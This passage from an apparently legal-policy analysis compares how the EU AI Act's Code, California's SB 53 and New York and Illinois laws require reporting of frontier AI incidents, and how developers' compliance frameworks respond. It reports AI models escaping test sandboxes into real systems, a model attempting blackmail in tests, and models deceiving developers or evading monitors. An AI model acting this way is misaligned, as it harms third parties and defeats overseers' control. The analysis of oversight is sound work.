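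Even the broader reading might not cover an escape from a test. Pistillo accepts that Article 2(8) arguably exempts testing before a company deploys a model internally, so the answer could depend on whether staff were already using the model for other work. There are at least two arguments against applying the exemption. First, Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and a lawyer might argue that the test met that description once the agent reached real systems. The obvious reply is that the developer meant to run a simulation. Second, the Commission treats versions from the same training run as one model. If an earlier version is already on sale, a test of the next one arguably doesn't come "before" the model reached the market.

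These arguments became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model the company used only internally. In October, lawyers were still contesting the Act's reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The case for coverage seems fairly strong if staff in the EU already use a model to build products, and much weaker if the company has only tested it. Until a court decides, developers make the first judgement about which of their models the Act covers, and outsiders may not know that a model exists.

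### Whether harmless misbehaviour has a deadline

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A company considers near misses when identifying risks, for example, and may have to review its framework after one. But Measure 9.3 sets reporting deadlines only for serious incidents, which is the main argument that harmless misbehaviour has no reporting deadline.

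A near miss can also require an updated Model Report, but only if it materially undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable. The company then has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, and five business days after that to share it with the AI Office. Officials can therefore learn about near misses this way, but it could easily take months.

The opposing argument is that some of the listed events need not cause measurable harm. The cybersecurity category covers a "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights. In the Code's glossary, "including" introduces the minimum that a term covers. On a literal reading, any cyberattack that a model leads to would count as a serious breach, even if the model stole and damaged nothing. Exfiltration covers mere access to securely stored weights by the model itself or an unauthorised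 person. The company would have five days to report either event.

A developer could reply that "serious" must exclude some breaches, or the word would be redundant. It could also point out that the Commission describes the duty as covering serious breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which might mean attacks on the developer's own systems rather than a model's attack on someone else's. But the Commission goes on to include cyberattacks in general, and the Code's only test is whether the model's involvement led to the breach. If an agent gets into another organisation's systems without permission, the case for applying the five-day deadline looks stronger than the case against. If the agent sees personal data there, the 15-day deadline for infringements of fundamental rights law might apply too.

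It is usually clear whether other misbehaviour counts as a serious incident. A model that lies to its user, cheats on a test or hides evidence from its monitors has caused one only if one of the listed harms follows. The Code treats deception as a source of systemic risk, so evidence of it may belong in the Model Report. Anthropic would probably have described the blackmail it found in its Claude Opus 4 tests there, with no deadline for an incident report because the victim was fictional.

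These reporting rules apply only if the Act covers the model. If an agent built on an unreleased model carried out an obvious cyberattack, its developer could still argue that the five-day deadline did not apply.

### What changed in August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce developers' duties under the Act. It also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they didn't follow the whole Code immediately. This period ended on 2 August 2026, a few days after the Hugging Face breach became public.

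The AI Office can now demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce risks. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53. A developer can also face a fine for giving the Office inaccurate information, which matters when outsiders can't see the documents to check them.

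The European Commission said it would keep using "technical compliance dialogues" with developers first, and turn to its formal powers where the dialogues were not enough. These dialogues may well improve how companies assess risk, but the public doesn't necessarily learn anything from them. By October 2026 the Office had sent formal information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The EU also amended the Act in 2026 through the AI Omnibus. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Wilson Sonsini found that it did not change the new powers over general-purpose models.

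The AI Office may not have enough people to use those powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Full Model Reports may have few readers outside the Office, so a problem that its staff miss may go unnoticed.

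## The state laws of California, New York and Illinois

The state laws are clearer than the EU's about models that stay in the lab. In California, New York and Illinois, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model that will use more than 10^26 computational operations. It must report incidents whether or not it sells or releases the model. But all three laws define a reportable incident so narrowly that a developer could see a model escape a test, lie to a user or delete a customer's files without having to report it.

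California's law has applied since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's could require a report of anything that happened in 2026.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have regulated how companies build frontier models as well as what they disclose. According to a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required developers to have safety protocols and a way to shut a model down before training it, and to hire an outside auditor. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

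Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. He objected that it targeted the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He then commissioned the expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

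Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the controls on training and release and relied mostly on disclosure. Anthropic supported it, contrasting it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Anthropic argued that without the bill, competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They argued that the revenue threshold would exempt small companies with powerful models, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

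The bill became much weaker between July and September 2025. The July version, as described in an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required developers to publish the results of their risk assessments, including those for models they used only internally. They would also have had to disclose any limits they placed on an outside evaluator's freedom to tell the public or officials what it found, so readers would have known when a company could block an evaluator's report.

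By September, developers only had to publish summaries of the assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The assessments of internal use had become confidential. Legislators had also removed a plan for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

The committee said the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The journalist Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the changes followed lobbying by the tech industry. These accounts are compatible, and neither shows which company or group asked for which change. The Senate accepted the amended bill by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

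### What California developers must publish

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires two main public documents. The first is the safety framework, which only large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must write. It has to cover ten topics, including:

- how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does about the risk
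- how it uses outside evaluators
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- how it manages risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight

The law sets no standard for any of these. A company can choose its own thresholds and safeguards, but it must then follow them, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

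This gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that promises in its framework to run a particular test before every release breaks the law if it skips the test, but a violation is much harder to prove if the company promises only "appropriate testing". This is one way the law could make documents more formulaic, although customers and researchers may still reward companies for being specific.

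The second document is a transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only give their website, a way to contact them, the model's release date, its supported languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took under their framework. A system card can serve as this report if it contains the required information.

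Good voluntary system cards already went well beyond what the law requires. The law does not require a company to publish a finding like Claude Opus 4's attempted blackmail unless it belongs in a summary of catastrophic risk. It probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to publish its testers' doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update, because the developer's own framework sets out when a modification is substantial enough for a new report, and excessive flattery falls far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe.

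"Deploy" also has a narrow meaning. It covers making a model available to others, but not giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate it. A developer can therefore use a model internally for months without publishing a transparency report on it.

### What goes to the state in confidence

Large developers must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they specify another "reasonable schedule". Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to see the summaries.

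The July bill would have made these assessments public, but it can be a misleading baseline because no US state law required companies to publish them before 2026. The public would lose information only if companies stopped publishing internal risk assessments that they used to release voluntarily.

The summaries are also limited as evidence because Cal OES receives the company's account of its own assessment, and SB 53 does not require sample transcripts like those the EU Code requires in a Model Report.

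### Misleading statements and redactions

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own framework. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

This ban could matter a great deal after an incident, because a company that has told the public its monitoring works takes a risk if it repeats the claim after learning otherwise. But the ban applies to statements, so a company that says nothing about an incident faces much less risk than one that plays it down. New York's original bill would also have banned materially misleading omissions in a developer's safety documents, but only if the developer made them knowingly.

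Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must keep the unredacted version for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. Readers can therefore usually tell that something is missing, which they often couldn't with voluntary documents. Business groups wanted developers to be able to omit sensitive information without justifying each redaction.

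### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The law's incident reports depend on the definition of a "critical safety incident". It has four categories, and legislators narrowed three of them between July and September 2025:

| Category | Bill in July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or exfiltration | The same, but only if it results in death or bodily injury |
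| Catastrophic risk | Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | The same words, with a revised definition of catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control | Loss of control that causes death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property rights | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | The same, but only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

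In July, the categories for model weights and deception needed no harm at all. In the enacted law, only deception doesn't.

California's model-weights category applies only when someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. If a foreign government copied a model and used it quietly for a year without hurting anyone, the developer would have no duty under this category to tell California. The EU Code requires the developer to report the same theft within five days. The harm could also come long after the theft, in a place where the developer would never connect the two.

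**Catastrophic risk.** This category requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing at least one of three things:

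- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law does not cover risks that arise from information already public in a similar form, lawful federal government activity, or harm involving other software if the model did not contribute materially. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

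The law does not make completely clear how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has "materialised". The most natural reading is that the harm must pass the threshold, so a $900 million cyberattack that injured nobody would fall short. The July bill also covered a model that *assisted* in a cyberattack, whereas the enacted wording covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. However, the enacted law broadened coverage by lowering the casualty threshold, which was 100 in the July bill.

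**Loss of control.** This category applies when a developer or user loses control of a frontier model and the loss causes death or bodily injury. One injured person is enough, so it covers much smaller events than the previous category. The law does not define "loss of control". If an agent escapes its restrictions and destroys a company's records without hurting anyone, the incident falls outside this category, although the July bill would have covered it.

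**Deception.** This category has several elements, and an event must meet all of them:

- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques
- it uses them against its developer
- it does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring
- this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour
- the way it happens demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A model that lies only to a customer does not meet the second element. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox without hiding anything probably does not meet the first. In the terms of METR's incident catalogue, the category covers some deception but not overreach alone. A model can therefore go far beyond its instructions without creating a reportable incident if it does so openly and nobody gets hurt.

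The exception for evaluations would cover tests that deliberately provoke a model to see whether it will scheme. It probably wouldn't cover a test of hacking skill in which the model unexpectedly deceived its developer, because the developer did not design that test to elicit deception. This distinction became important when agents broke out of cybersecurity tests in 2026.

The last element is the hardest to apply. A developer has to decide whether a particular deception shows a materially greater risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. If a model disabled its own monitoring, one company could treat that as obvious evidence of greater risk, while another might point out that the model was only trying to finish a coding task. Both could be sincere. The developer makes the first judgement, using evidence that outsiders may never see.

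Official descriptions can make the reporting duty sound broader than it is. A press release on Wiener's California State Senate website lists major cyberattacks and loss of model control among the incidents companies must report. Under the enacted text, a major cyberattack by a model generally has to injure someone or cause enormous damage before the company must report it.

### How a California report works

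A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. According to the committee's analysis, the developer would still have to report to Cal OES within 15 days.

The 24-hour rule sets an extra deadline for events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. It does not add a fifth category for dangerous events that haven't hurt anyone yet, so it would not require a developer to call the police about one, though the developer might well do so anyway.

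The reporting form asks for four things:

1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. a short and plain statement describing it
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A company could answer all four in a page. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to send updates, as it would under the EU Code. Business groups nevertheless complained that the facts might not be clear within 15 days. They wanted flexibility for investigations and at least 60 days to correct violations.

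Anyone can use the same form, but it is likely to work badly for outsiders. A user who sees an agent misbehave would have to explain why the event meets the legal definition, often without access to the developer's logs. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

The reports, the internal-use summaries and covered employees' whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. The exemption covers incident reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services pursuant to this section", which seems to include those from the public. The legislature reasoned that the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. State officials can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

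The exemption stops outsiders from obtaining reports from the state's files, but a developer can still publish its own account, and a user who files a report can still post the evidence online. If a company reported an incident to the state and said nothing publicly, people would probably have to wait for a leak, a lawsuit or another witness to learn of it.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The committee's analysis describes the report as a published summary. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

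The summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so it could omit unreviewed reports from the public, much as the FAA's count omitted uninvestigated near misses. Readers would have no way to tell how many reports were left out.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

An employee can report misbehaviour that a company has decided not to disclose. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law.

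The protection is fairly strong for those who qualify. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern, and report quarterly to directors and officers.

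But the protection leaves out some of the people most likely to notice a problem. The July bill covered contractors and would have stopped developers from using contracts to prevent outside assessors from giving information to the authorities. The September amendments removed contractors, and the committee acknowledged that this left external testers and auditors unprotected. Winshell (2025) criticised these late changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer in another team can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 preserves. But that law mainly protects people who report a violation, and harmless misbehaviour that falls outside the incident definition may not be a violation.

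SB 53 does not protect employees who take their concerns to a journalist. It encourages them to raise problems inside the company or with officials, so an employee who is the first to notice misbehaviour is more likely to report it privately than publicly.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the California law's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. They apply to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow their own framework, or that make a banned statement. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't. The same is true in New York and Illinois.

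### The definition that New York dropped

New York came close to requiring reports of many more incidents. In 2025 its legislature passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. The bill required developers to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours. That meant either a known case of "critical harm" (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes) or one of the following:

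- a frontier model autonomously engaging in behaviour that a user did not request
- theft, malicious use, accidental release, unauthorised access or escape of a frontier model's weights
- critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a frontier model

These four kinds of event counted only if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but they did not need to harm anyone. The list closely follows Inside Global Tech's description of the "AI safety incidents" in SB 1047.

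The original RAISE definition differs greatly from California's. Suppose an agent in a cybersecurity test breaks out of its sandbox and enters a real company's network, then leaves without damaging anything. Under the original RAISE definition, the developer would have had at least two reasons to report it: the model had done something nobody asked for, and a technical control had failed. The developer could still have argued that the event was not evidence of increased risk, but that argument would have been hard to defend. Under California's definition, the same event is reportable only if the agent also deceived its developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

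The original bill also banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to keep records of their tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing much of this. Her version used California's 15-day deadline and required a report only once an incident had definitely happened. City & State New York (2025) reports that talks seemed to reach a stalemate because legislators could not accept such a significant weakening. Legislative leaders won back the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report on a "reasonable belief", but not the original definition of an incident.

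Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The agreed changes followed through a "chapter amendment", a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill on the understanding that legislators will revise it. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe this as a way for Hochul to avoid a veto.

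The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaced the original text with one based largely on SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, gives the amendment's signing date as 27 March 2026. The original bill was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, around 19 March, so its broader definition may formally have been in force for about a week before the amendment moved the start date to January 2027.

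The main reason for the rewrite was consistency with California. A shared definition lets a developer train its staff on one set of criteria and lets officials in different states compare reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice. There was also a reasonable objection to the original wording, because AI agents constantly take steps that their users didn't specifically request, and a nervous company might have sent the state many trivial reports. The California Report had warned about that problem.

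But these arguments support a clearer definition better than they support one that mostly requires someone to have been hurt. The original already excluded events that provided no evidence of increased risk, and New York could have added examples or a severity scale, as the FAA did for near misses. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline but gave up the definition, which was probably more important because the deadline doesn't apply to incidents that companies don't have to report.

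### What New York and Illinois change

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same four categories of critical safety incident as California and New York. All three states also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, and all exempt incident reports from public records requests. The main differences are:

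| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
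| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| First annual report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The "reasonable belief" trigger in New York and Illinois is a useful improvement. It starts the reporting period once a company has learned enough facts to believe that an incident happened. In California, a company might argue that it hasn't "discovered" an incident until its investigation is complete.

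New York's new office, which will be funded by fees from large developers, has more room to develop the rules. It can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including information that developers must provide after an incident, so it could ask for something closer to the EU's follow-up reports. New York's law also requires developers to describe their frameworks "in detail", a phrase California's law doesn't use.

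*Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a New York State Senate statement from the bill's sponsor, lists expanded access to incident reports among the law's advantages over California's. In the final text, this seems to mean access for other officials. The new office can choose to share reports with any government body, but the shared copies, like the originals, are exempt from public records requests.

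Illinois's main addition is the annual audit. Advocates had pushed for audits in California and New York without success, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, compared AI in the Daily Herald to cars, electricity and air travel, which governments regulated with safeguards instead of banning.

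Under SB 315, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's rules on frameworks and safety documents, and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

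The audits could affect who reports misbehaviour first, because an outsider with real access will check the company's work and the public will see at least part of the result. However, the required audit covers the section of the law on frameworks and transparency. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether the company failed to report something. The auditor may still find such a failure, because the company has to follow its framework, which must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

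The audits also can't fix the narrow definition, since an auditor could find that a company had correctly classified alarming escapes as unreportable. The developer can redact the published report to protect its trade secrets or security, so readers might not learn what the auditor saw, and even state officials are entitled only to a redacted version.

### When a federal report can replace a state one

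All three laws let a developer follow a federal incident reporting standard instead of the state's own. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard counts as complying with California's reporting rules as long as it meets that standard. If it fails to meet the standard, it also violates state law.

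If Cal OES designated a federal standard, California could stop receiving incident reports directly, because the standard does not have to require developers to send them to the state. California's annual summary might then leave out those incidents, since it covers only what the office has reviewed. New York avoids this problem by requiring developers to send its office a copy of any incident report at the same time as they send it to federal authorities.

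Illinois accepts compliance with federal rules in place of its own only if those rules also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. It then treats a developer that meets the federal rules as complying with the whole Act, while in New York meeting them replaces only the duty to report incidents.

These clauses partly address the complaint that companies will face different rules in different states, but they would not satisfy opponents who want no state regulation. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that Trump's order sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. The clauses apply only to US federal standards, so a developer that has already fully reported an incident to the EU's AI Office must still report it to any state whose definition it meets.

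## The first compliance documents, January to September 2026: fuller or more formulaic?

California requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks but lets them decide what to promise in them. In response, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new document for regulators and kept their older policy as a voluntary one. The new documents cover some risks that the old ones left out. They also repeat much of the laws' wording, and some of the promises in them are so loose that it would be hard to prove a company had broken them.

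### Two documents in place of one

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said it would use the plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from 2023, would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice.

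The compliance framework covers more risks than the RSP. Anthropic says the RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in fields such as AI development. The compliance framework adds cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic introduced its first risk tiers for manipulation in March 2026, probably because the EU Code treats manipulation as a systemic risk. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation.

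OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. It serves as the company's safety framework in California and as the EU public summary of the fuller framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office. OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

Splitting the documents matters because SB 53 only obliges a company to follow its designated framework, so the company can choose which of its promises become legally binding. Anthropic had praised the law for ensuring that developers couldn't quietly abandon their safety practices. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped some of the company's best-known commitments. The previous version had promised to pause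 training if a model's capabilities outran the company's security, whereas the new one promises to delay development if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead of its competitors.

Anthropic explained that change openly and at length, but SB 53 probably had no bearing on it, because the RSP was no longer the document the law enforced.

Other changes in the same revision were easier to miss. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of developers' frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what had changed. In its account of RSP 3.0, Anthropic did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes, even in general terms. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

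Anthropic's old RSP promised plans for audits that would sample whether security controls worked, along with regular tests by well-known outside experts. The nearest equivalent is now in the compliance framework, where Anthropic writes that its controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". This version is legally binding but omits most of the earlier detail.

Changes to the compliance framework are also hard to follow. Anthropic had issued four versions by July 2026 and published a changelog describing each. But Zhu found that the three earlier versions were no longer on the company's portal, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

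### How specific the promises are

OpenAI's compliance framework defines three tiers of risk each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A model reaches the second tier for loss of control if, among other things, it can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". OpenAI doesn't state how often the model must succeed or in which tests. It describes its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds", but the published descriptions contain no numbers.

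Companies could be more precise. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, includes a sample cyberattack threshold that a model crosses if it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Under the template, developers also run lighter tests each time effective compute (training computation adjusted for efficiency gains) doubles and before they give a model to new teams. OpenAI says only that it may run such tests "from time to time" at "appropriate trigger points". METR does not claim that following the template would make a model's risks acceptable, but outsiders could tell whether a company had followed it.

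Much of the wording in these documents is now standard. OpenAI and METR define cyber risk in nearly identical terms, presumably because both drew on the EU Code. OpenAI's definition of loss of control repeats SB 53's list of crimes. Shared wording makes the frameworks easier to compare, and it does no harm if the documents keep their specific content.

xAI's safety framework became less specific in 2026. In 2025, its main condition for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. That standard was very lenient, but anyone who ran the test could check whether a model met it. In June 2026, xAI replaced it with general "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and a margin of security, wording close to the EU Code's. Zhu counted 44 material changes in that revision and found no public explanation for any of them. If xAI counts as a large frontier developer,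 it may have broken SB 53's requirement to publicly justify material changes.

Microsoft offers the clearest case of a legal minimum replacing a stricter promise. It used to commit to discussing improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in its changelog that it did so to align "with regulatory obligations".

Meta's April 2026 revision was both fuller and looser than the version it replaced. It added 57 commitments, more than any other revision Zhu traced. For models found to pose a high risk, it also replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations", a change Meta stated plainly in its changelog.

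### Incident reporting in the frameworks

SB 53 requires each framework to explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. OpenAI's compliance framework summarises the company's internal response plan. OpenAI expects to learn of incidents from sources including automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. Staff then judge whether the event is a safety incident and how severe it is, investigate the cause, and work out whether any law requires a report.

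If a law covers the incident, OpenAI promises to inform "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines", but it doesn't name the authorities or the deadlines. For incidents that no law covers, it promises only to consider whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". OpenAI could thoroughly investigate a model's harmless escape, fix the cause and tell nobody outside the company without breaking its framework.

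Little of this seems to be new. Two months before SB 53 took effect, OpenAI described formal plans for AI safety incidents in a survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The plans included escalation thresholds, designated leads and staff on call. The law made part of this practice an enforceable commitment. It could matter more at Google DeepMind, where the institute found no information on how the company reports serious incidents.

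Anthropic said that its compliance framework also covers how it responds to safety incidents. Its voluntary policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has no separate section on incidents, but it has detailed sections on Risk Reports, including how Anthropic publishes and redacts them and how outsiders review them. According to Zhu, Anthropic writes them every three to six months. These reports, which Anthropic chooses to write, could reveal misbehaviour to the public between model releases.

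### A system card beside the law's list

OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early February 2026, was one of the first major models released after SB 53 took effect. The law requires basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and summaries of the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps taken under the company's framework.

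The table applies that list to three disclosures about GPT-5.3-Codex described in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). For comparison, it also includes two kinds of misbehaviour finding from Anthropic's system cards.

| Disclosure | Required or volunteered? |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex: a "High" rating for cybersecurity risk | Required, as the result of a catastrophic risk assessment |
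| GPT-5.3-Codex: no long-range autonomy in indirect tests | Required in summary, if the assessment relied on it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex: when OpenAI thinks its extra safeguards apply | Arguably required, as a step under its framework |
| Anthropic's cards: individual cases of a model deceiving users or exceeding its task | Volunteered, unless the company's assessment of catastrophic risk depends on them |
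| Claude Opus 4 (2025): Apollo Research's advice not to deploy an early version | Volunteered, because the law asks how far outsiders took part and not what they advised |

The GPT-5.3-Codex disclosures cover what the model can do and how the company responded. No item on the law's list directly requires a company to report what a model did wrong. Even where misbehaviour affects the assessment of catastrophic risk, a one-sentence summary might be enough to comply.

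The most useful public evidence about misbehaviour still comes mostly from voluntary disclosures. METR's incident catalogue relies heavily on Anthropic's system cards. If Anthropic reduced them to the legal minimum, many findings of that kind could disappear without the company breaking the law.

The rules are even less specific about models that developers use internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what developers should disclose about these models. They suggest, for example, reporting how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tested models' ability to fool its monitors. OpenAI's compliance framework covers internal use only "in some cases".

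Some companies volunteer part of this. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed how widely its staff had used Mythos Preview during the later stages of the model's development, and that staff reported getting about four times as much done with it. In another case, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Under SB 53, companies send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state in confidence, so the public depends on them to volunteer findings like these.

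### The Midas Project's two complaints

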